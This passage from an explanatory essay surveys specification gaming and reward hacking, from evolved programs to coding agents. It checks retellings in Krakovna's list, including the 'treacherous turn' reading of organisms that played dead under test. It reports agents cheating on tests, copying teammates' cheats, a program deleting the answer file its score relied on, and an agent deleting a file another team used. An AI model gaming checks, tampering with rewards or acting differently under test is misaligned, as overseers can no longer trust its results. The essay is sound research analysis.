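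GenProg was guided only by a score, but language models also respond to instructions, and Zhong and colleagues found that the wording of those instructions strongly affected how often the models cheated. On the short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest. On the software projects, letting it flag a task for human attention and stop reduced its cheating rate from 54% to 9%. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the models then did worse on the ordinary versions of the tasks.

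Cheating also spreads differently among language models than in an evolutionary algorithm, where a rejected candidate leaves no offspring. In experiments for *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) let agents read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the agents had been told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected.

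Cheating rates vary widely between current models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheated across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for an older Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than fooling a test. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

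Studies conflict on whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero (2026) compares two of them in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Using *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Using *SpecBench*, Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in stronger models. Differences in what the benchmarks measure may partly explain the conflict. A weak programmer will have a large gap on *SpecBench* even without trying to cheat, while *ImpossibleBench* counts only successful cheats, so it misses a weak model's failed attempts.

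## How do alignment writers retell the stories, and are the retellings accurate?

Lehman and colleagues drew the connection to alignment themselves. They compare the evolved programs' exploits to what happens when people are pressured to raise a social statistic, citing Goodhart's law and the similar Campbell's law. They also connect misspecified fitness functions to a worry in AI safety research that a sensible-looking reward function can produce perverse results. They suggest that running evolutionary experiments could train people's intuitions about incentives. They report that experienced practitioners do develop better intuitions, but still see comical results in new simulations.

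The collection makes this link for one of its four categories, but later writers sometimes extend it to all of them. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) describes the collection as a set of specification gaming cases. That description fits the failures, but not Tierra's parasites or the elbow-walking robot.

### A spreadsheet of loopholes

The stories reached many alignment readers through a spreadsheet that Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind published in April 2018. She started with 30 examples, merged from lists by Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan, Lehman and others, and invited readers to submit more. She includes only specification gaming, not behaviour that is merely surprising or mediocre. By her estimate, the work took only about ten hours because other people had found and summarised most of the examples.

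The list *Specification Gaming Examples* has 62 entries in a copy saved in April 2024. Twelve credit Lehman and colleagues, and two more cite their collection as the original source. Another three retell stories that also appear there but credit other people. The list already had about 60 entries in April 2020, and its newest example dates from 2021, so it had almost stopped growing before coding agents became common.

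Krakovna uses the list to argue that the problem needs general solutions. In her view, fifty examples make the common reply to a single example, that the designer could simply close the loophole, less convincing, because somebody missed each loophole even though it looks obvious in hindsight.

This is a fair point about foresight, but the examples come from dozens of unrelated projects over nearly four decades, so their number doesn't show that any one system had more loopholes than its designers could close. Experiments that needed several repairs are better evidence of that. Ofria, for example, made three attempts to stop his organisms from replicating faster. The list's entry on his work describes the first two attempts but omits the third, which worked, and the spreadsheet has no column for repairs.

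### Gaming a score and tampering with it

In 2020 Krakovna and eight colleagues at DeepMind wrote an article around the list. In its main example, a simulated robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block over. Krakovna and colleagues consider this a good sign when testing a learning algorithm, because the algorithm found a new way to raise its score, though it is a problem for anyone who wants the blocks stacked.

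They also answer the objection that simulator bugs don't matter because the real world has no simulator. In their view, the mistake is a false assumption that the designer may not have noticed. The designer of a traffic-routing system, for example, could assume that the road network's software has no security holes. This makes Sims's twitching swimmers more relevant to real systems than they first appear, although the traffic example is hypothetical.

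Krakovna had earlier used the examples to separate reward gaming from reward tampering. In gaming, the reward function is badly designed, as with a boat-racing agent that went in circles hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. In tampering, the reward function is badly implemented or the agent has access to it. She put Q\*bert's blinking platforms under tampering because they came from a bug. The 2020 article treats simulator bugs as false assumptions. It defines tampering more narrowly, as an agent manipulating the objective itself, such as a reward function stored on a computer, so the blinking platforms would no longer count.

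At the time, Krakovna said there were no real examples of an agent gaining control of the reward channel, probably because agents had too few actions available. Two entries in her list are hard to reconcile with this. The program that deleted the trusted answer file removed what its score depended on, though it did not write the score itself. The other is Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s and which could modify its own rules of thumb. According to Gwern Branwen's web essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, some rules edited valuable results to claim credit for them, and Lenat responded by making Eurisko's core unmodifiable. The two cases still support Krakovna's explanation, because both programs could change files or records that a game-playing agent normally cannot.

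### Ofria's organisms as a "treacherous turn"

Muehlhauser (2021), in *Treacherous turns in the wild*, drew a stronger conclusion from Ofria's organisms, that a "treacherous turn" had already happened at least once, twenty years earlier. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used the term in 2014 for an AI that behaves well in a controlled test because it realises that this will get it released, and reveals its real aims only once people can no longer stop it. Muehlhauser was replying to some people who had told him that this was unrealistic, even for a superintelligent machine.

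Muehlhauser's definition is less demanding than Bostrom's, requiring only that a system learn to detect when someone is testing it, hide an unwanted property during the test, and show that property afterwards. The organisms that stopped replicating in response to the test's fixed inputs meet this definition, if "learn" includes selection over generations. The later organisms, which performed the rate-boosting tasks only some of the time, do not meet it, because they did not detect the test and behaved the same way inside and outside it. Neither group fits Bostrom's account, in which an AI works out that behaving well will serve its goals.

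The story shows that a program can pass a test and misbehave afterwards without being intelligent, but it is not evidence that an AI would plan to do so. One of Muehlhauser's readers brought up the Volkswagen emissions scandal, but in that case the human designers did the planning, deliberately building a system that behaved differently under test.

Muehlhauser quotes the collection's account in full, so readers can compare it with his summary. Krakovna's list repeats only the summary, almost word for word. There, the organisms recognised "when they were in the test environment" and played dead "so they would not be eliminated". In the collection, they recognised particular inputs and halted, so the retelling adds a motive and an awareness of being in a test.

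### Which form of Goodhart's law?

Goodhart originally remarked that he expected statistical regularities to collapse once somebody used them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. It appeared four days after the collection's first preprint. Assigning the stories to the four variants is a matter of judgement. The definitions below follow the summaries in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) and *Embedded Agency* (2019).

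| Variant | Why the measure fails | Closest story |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | It correlates imperfectly with the goal, so selection also favours the difference between them | Q\*bert networks ranked on a single game |
| Extremal | Its relationship to the goal changes at extreme values | Carbon atoms all at one point |
| Causal | It goes along with the goal but does not cause it | Networks that ate in alternation |
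| Adversarial | Others with their own goals exploit it | Ofria's organisms |

*Embedded Agency* illustrates the regressional variant of Goodhart's law with a team that picks basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest are not necessarily the best. Similarly, one lucky game in the Q\*bert experiment could rank a mediocre network first.

Extremal cases are the most common in the collection. The physicists' energy model worked only for ordinary arrangements of carbon, and Sims's simulator worked only for ordinary movements. The 20-metre lens is another example. *Embedded Agency* describes this variant as harder to anticipate because the relationship between the measure and the goal changes abruptly.

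*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example of the causal variant. If informative answers tend to be longer, a scoring model may learn to reward length, and selecting answers by their score then produces longer answers that are no better. In the food experiment, correct choices would normally result from learning, but the networks made them another way.

The adversarial variant fits less well. Ofria's organisms competed to replicate regardless of what his filter measured, but they had no goals in the ordinary sense. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reserves "adversarial" for a system that actively manipulates the measure, and describes its own models as not powerful enough to do so. Yet GenProg's random edits produced a program that deleted the answer file, which depended more on access to the file than on intelligence.

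Plain software bugs fit none of the variants of Goodhart's law well. The tic-tac-toe network that crashed its opponents did win its games, and winning was the tournament's goal. Feldt's overflow could count as extremal, because the enormous forces were outside the range the simulator could handle, but the bug alone explains what happened.

### Networks that never saw a mushroom

Most of the list's entries match their sources. The entry on Q\*bert's jump off the pyramid follows the original paper, in which the player earns an extra life, rather than the collection, in which the game fails to count the death. The entry on the blinking platforms quotes the paper exactly but omits that the network Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained usually failed to trigger the bug. The entry on the vibrating soft robots cites the 2013 robot paper as the original source, but that paper does not mention the exploit.

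The entry on mushrooms contains a factual error. According to the list, neural networks, evolved to classify edible and poisonous mushrooms, exploited the alternating order of the data and learned nothing about "the input images". The experiment was about memory and used no images.

In *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015) gave each network ten inputs. Eight indicated which food item was present, four for summer foods and four for winter foods. The other two signalled reward or punishment after the network ate something, and a single output determined whether it ate. The researchers left out vision to represent a brain that has already recognised an object and must decide what to do about it.

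A network's lifetime lasted three years, each with a five-day summer and a five-day winter. Every day it encountered all four of that season's foods, so it made 120 decisions in a lifetime. Two foods in each season were nutritious and two were poisonous, and the researchers chose which at random for each lifetime. A network had to learn by trial which foods were safe, and remember through the winter what it had learned about the summer foods.

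The alternating order made all of this unnecessary. A network that abstained right after a reward and ate at all other times would make at most one mistake in its lifetime.

In the published experiment, the items came in random order. Eating everything scored 0.5, a perfect record scored 1, and the more successful of the two main types of network had a median score of 0.94. With the items in alternating order, the simple rule would have scored higher than 0.94 over 120 decisions without using memory, so there was little selection pressure for memory to evolve.

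### The circuit and the gripper

Two other entries are judgement calls. In one, Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone without any timing components. After 5,000 generations it worked perfectly. Performance got worse when Thompson disabled parts of the chip that weren't connected to the main circuit. Those parts apparently affected the rest through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

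Branwen's essay gives details that both the collection and the list leave out. The circuit worked perfectly only within the temperature range of about 10°C it was exposed to during two weeks of evolution. It also worked less well in a different area of the same chip. Further evolution fixed that, but the new version then worked less well in the original area.

Lehman and colleagues treat Thompson's circuit as an unexpected but valid solution, while Krakovna lists it as specification gaming. By the list's definition, it is gaming only if the intended outcome included working on other chips or at other temperatures. Branwen raises a similar doubt about another evolved circuit, which was supposed to produce an oscillating signal but instead picked up radio signals from nearby computers. Branwen suggests that this could be a case of biased data, with the laboratory as the dataset. That explanation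 also fits Thompson's circuit, because the chip and the room temperature stayed the same in every test, as did the alternating order of the food.

The collection and the list mostly agree about the gripper, but their verdict is open to question. The researchers wanted a variety of controllers that would move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. When they disabled the gripper by keeping it closed, they expected the arm only to push the box around. Instead, one controller pushed the box towards the arm's base, then swept the gripper across the table fast enough to force its fingers open around the box. Lehman and colleagues say this undermined the experimenters' intent, but the arm did move the box to many places.

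The list omits a similar story from the collection. In 1996 David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving networks to move a simulated robot arm to a target when evolution suddenly began to take five times as long. A change to the simulator had accidentally disabled the arm's main motor. The arm still reached the target by repeatedly whipping its elbow round, so that inertia turned the whole robot.

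Both robot arms got around a disabled part and did the task. The main difference is that one group of researchers had disabled the part deliberately, and the score did not reflect this. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that they have no objective way to distinguish gaming from desirable novelty, and these two arms show why that is difficult.

### The tank legend

The word "images" in the mushroom entry makes that story resemble a much older one. In a common version, the US Army trains a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. It does well until the army tests it on new pictures. The photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

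Branwen searched for the source of the tank story and concluded that the events probably never happened. Every citation led to another retelling. The versions differ on the decade, whose tanks they were, and whether the clue was clouds, shadows or how the film was developed. The story likely began with a talk in Los Angeles in the early 1960s. After the talk, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones. There is no sign that anyone confirmed this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, used the story in 2008 but warned that it might not be true.

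Named experimenters vouch for the collection's stories, and Branwen recommends real examples like these over the legend. Some entries in Krakovna's list have weaker support, because readers can find out who told the story but not whether it is accurate. One, about a robot vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers on its back, comes from a tweet, and another comes from a comment on the forum Hacker News.

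The tank story also has a real counterpart. Thomas Dietterich's team photographed 54 kinds of insects in alcohol, one kind at a time. The bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day, and the classifier identified the insects by the bubbles.

### Objections to arguing from the stories

Branwen objects that the tank legend gives listeners no idea how common or serious biased data is. Accurate anecdotes have the same limitation and can mislead people about how often something happens. Lehman and colleagues infer from the number and variety of their stories that surprise is common in digital evolution, but they had asked only for surprises, so their method cannot support this conclusion. The anecdotes are better suited to showing that a kind of failure is possible, which takes only one well-documented case. Some readers of Krakovna's list value it for this reason.

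Researchers closed most of the loopholes, but only after someone noticed them, and the anecdotes can't include exploits that nobody noticed. Closing a loophole also doesn't guarantee success. The physicists gave up their carbon search after the second violation, and GenProg found no correct repairs when researchers reran it with better tests.

Branwen argues, as do Krakovna and colleagues, that the problem grows as search algorithms become more powerful, because a stronger algorithm can find exploits that a weaker one may miss. The Q\*bert results give this some support. After the equivalent of one hour of training, none of the three networks averaged more than 8,000 points, but after five hours the best averaged about 263,000 by exploiting the bug.

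Another objection is that words such as "cheating" and "playing dead" suggest intent. Lehman and colleagues note that evolution lacks foresight and intentions, yet they also write of its "creative mischief". In a passage that Branwen quotes, Irpan imagines a learning algorithm as a demon that deliberately misinterprets its reward, an exercise he calls "a bit ridiculous" but productive. It is useful to designers because it makes them look for loopholes, but it is a wrong description of Ofria's organisms and makes them seem closer to Bostrom's scheming AI than they are.

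Finally, most modern neural networks are not trained by evolution. Chrabaszcz and colleagues found that their evolutionary algorithm behaved quite differently from standard reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour in response to rewards. On some games the evolutionary algorithm exploited the environment and did much better, while on others it got stuck on poor strategies. An exploit found by evolution might therefore not appear under another training method.

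Krakovna's list includes systems trained by reinforcement learning that repeat several of the evolved programs' exploits. Sims's falling creatures resemble a 2018 agent that could redesign its own body, grew extremely long legs and fell forward to reach its goal. Feldt's overflow has a counterpart in a simulated running robot from 2021. These exploits seem to have depended more on the flaw in the task than on the method that found it.
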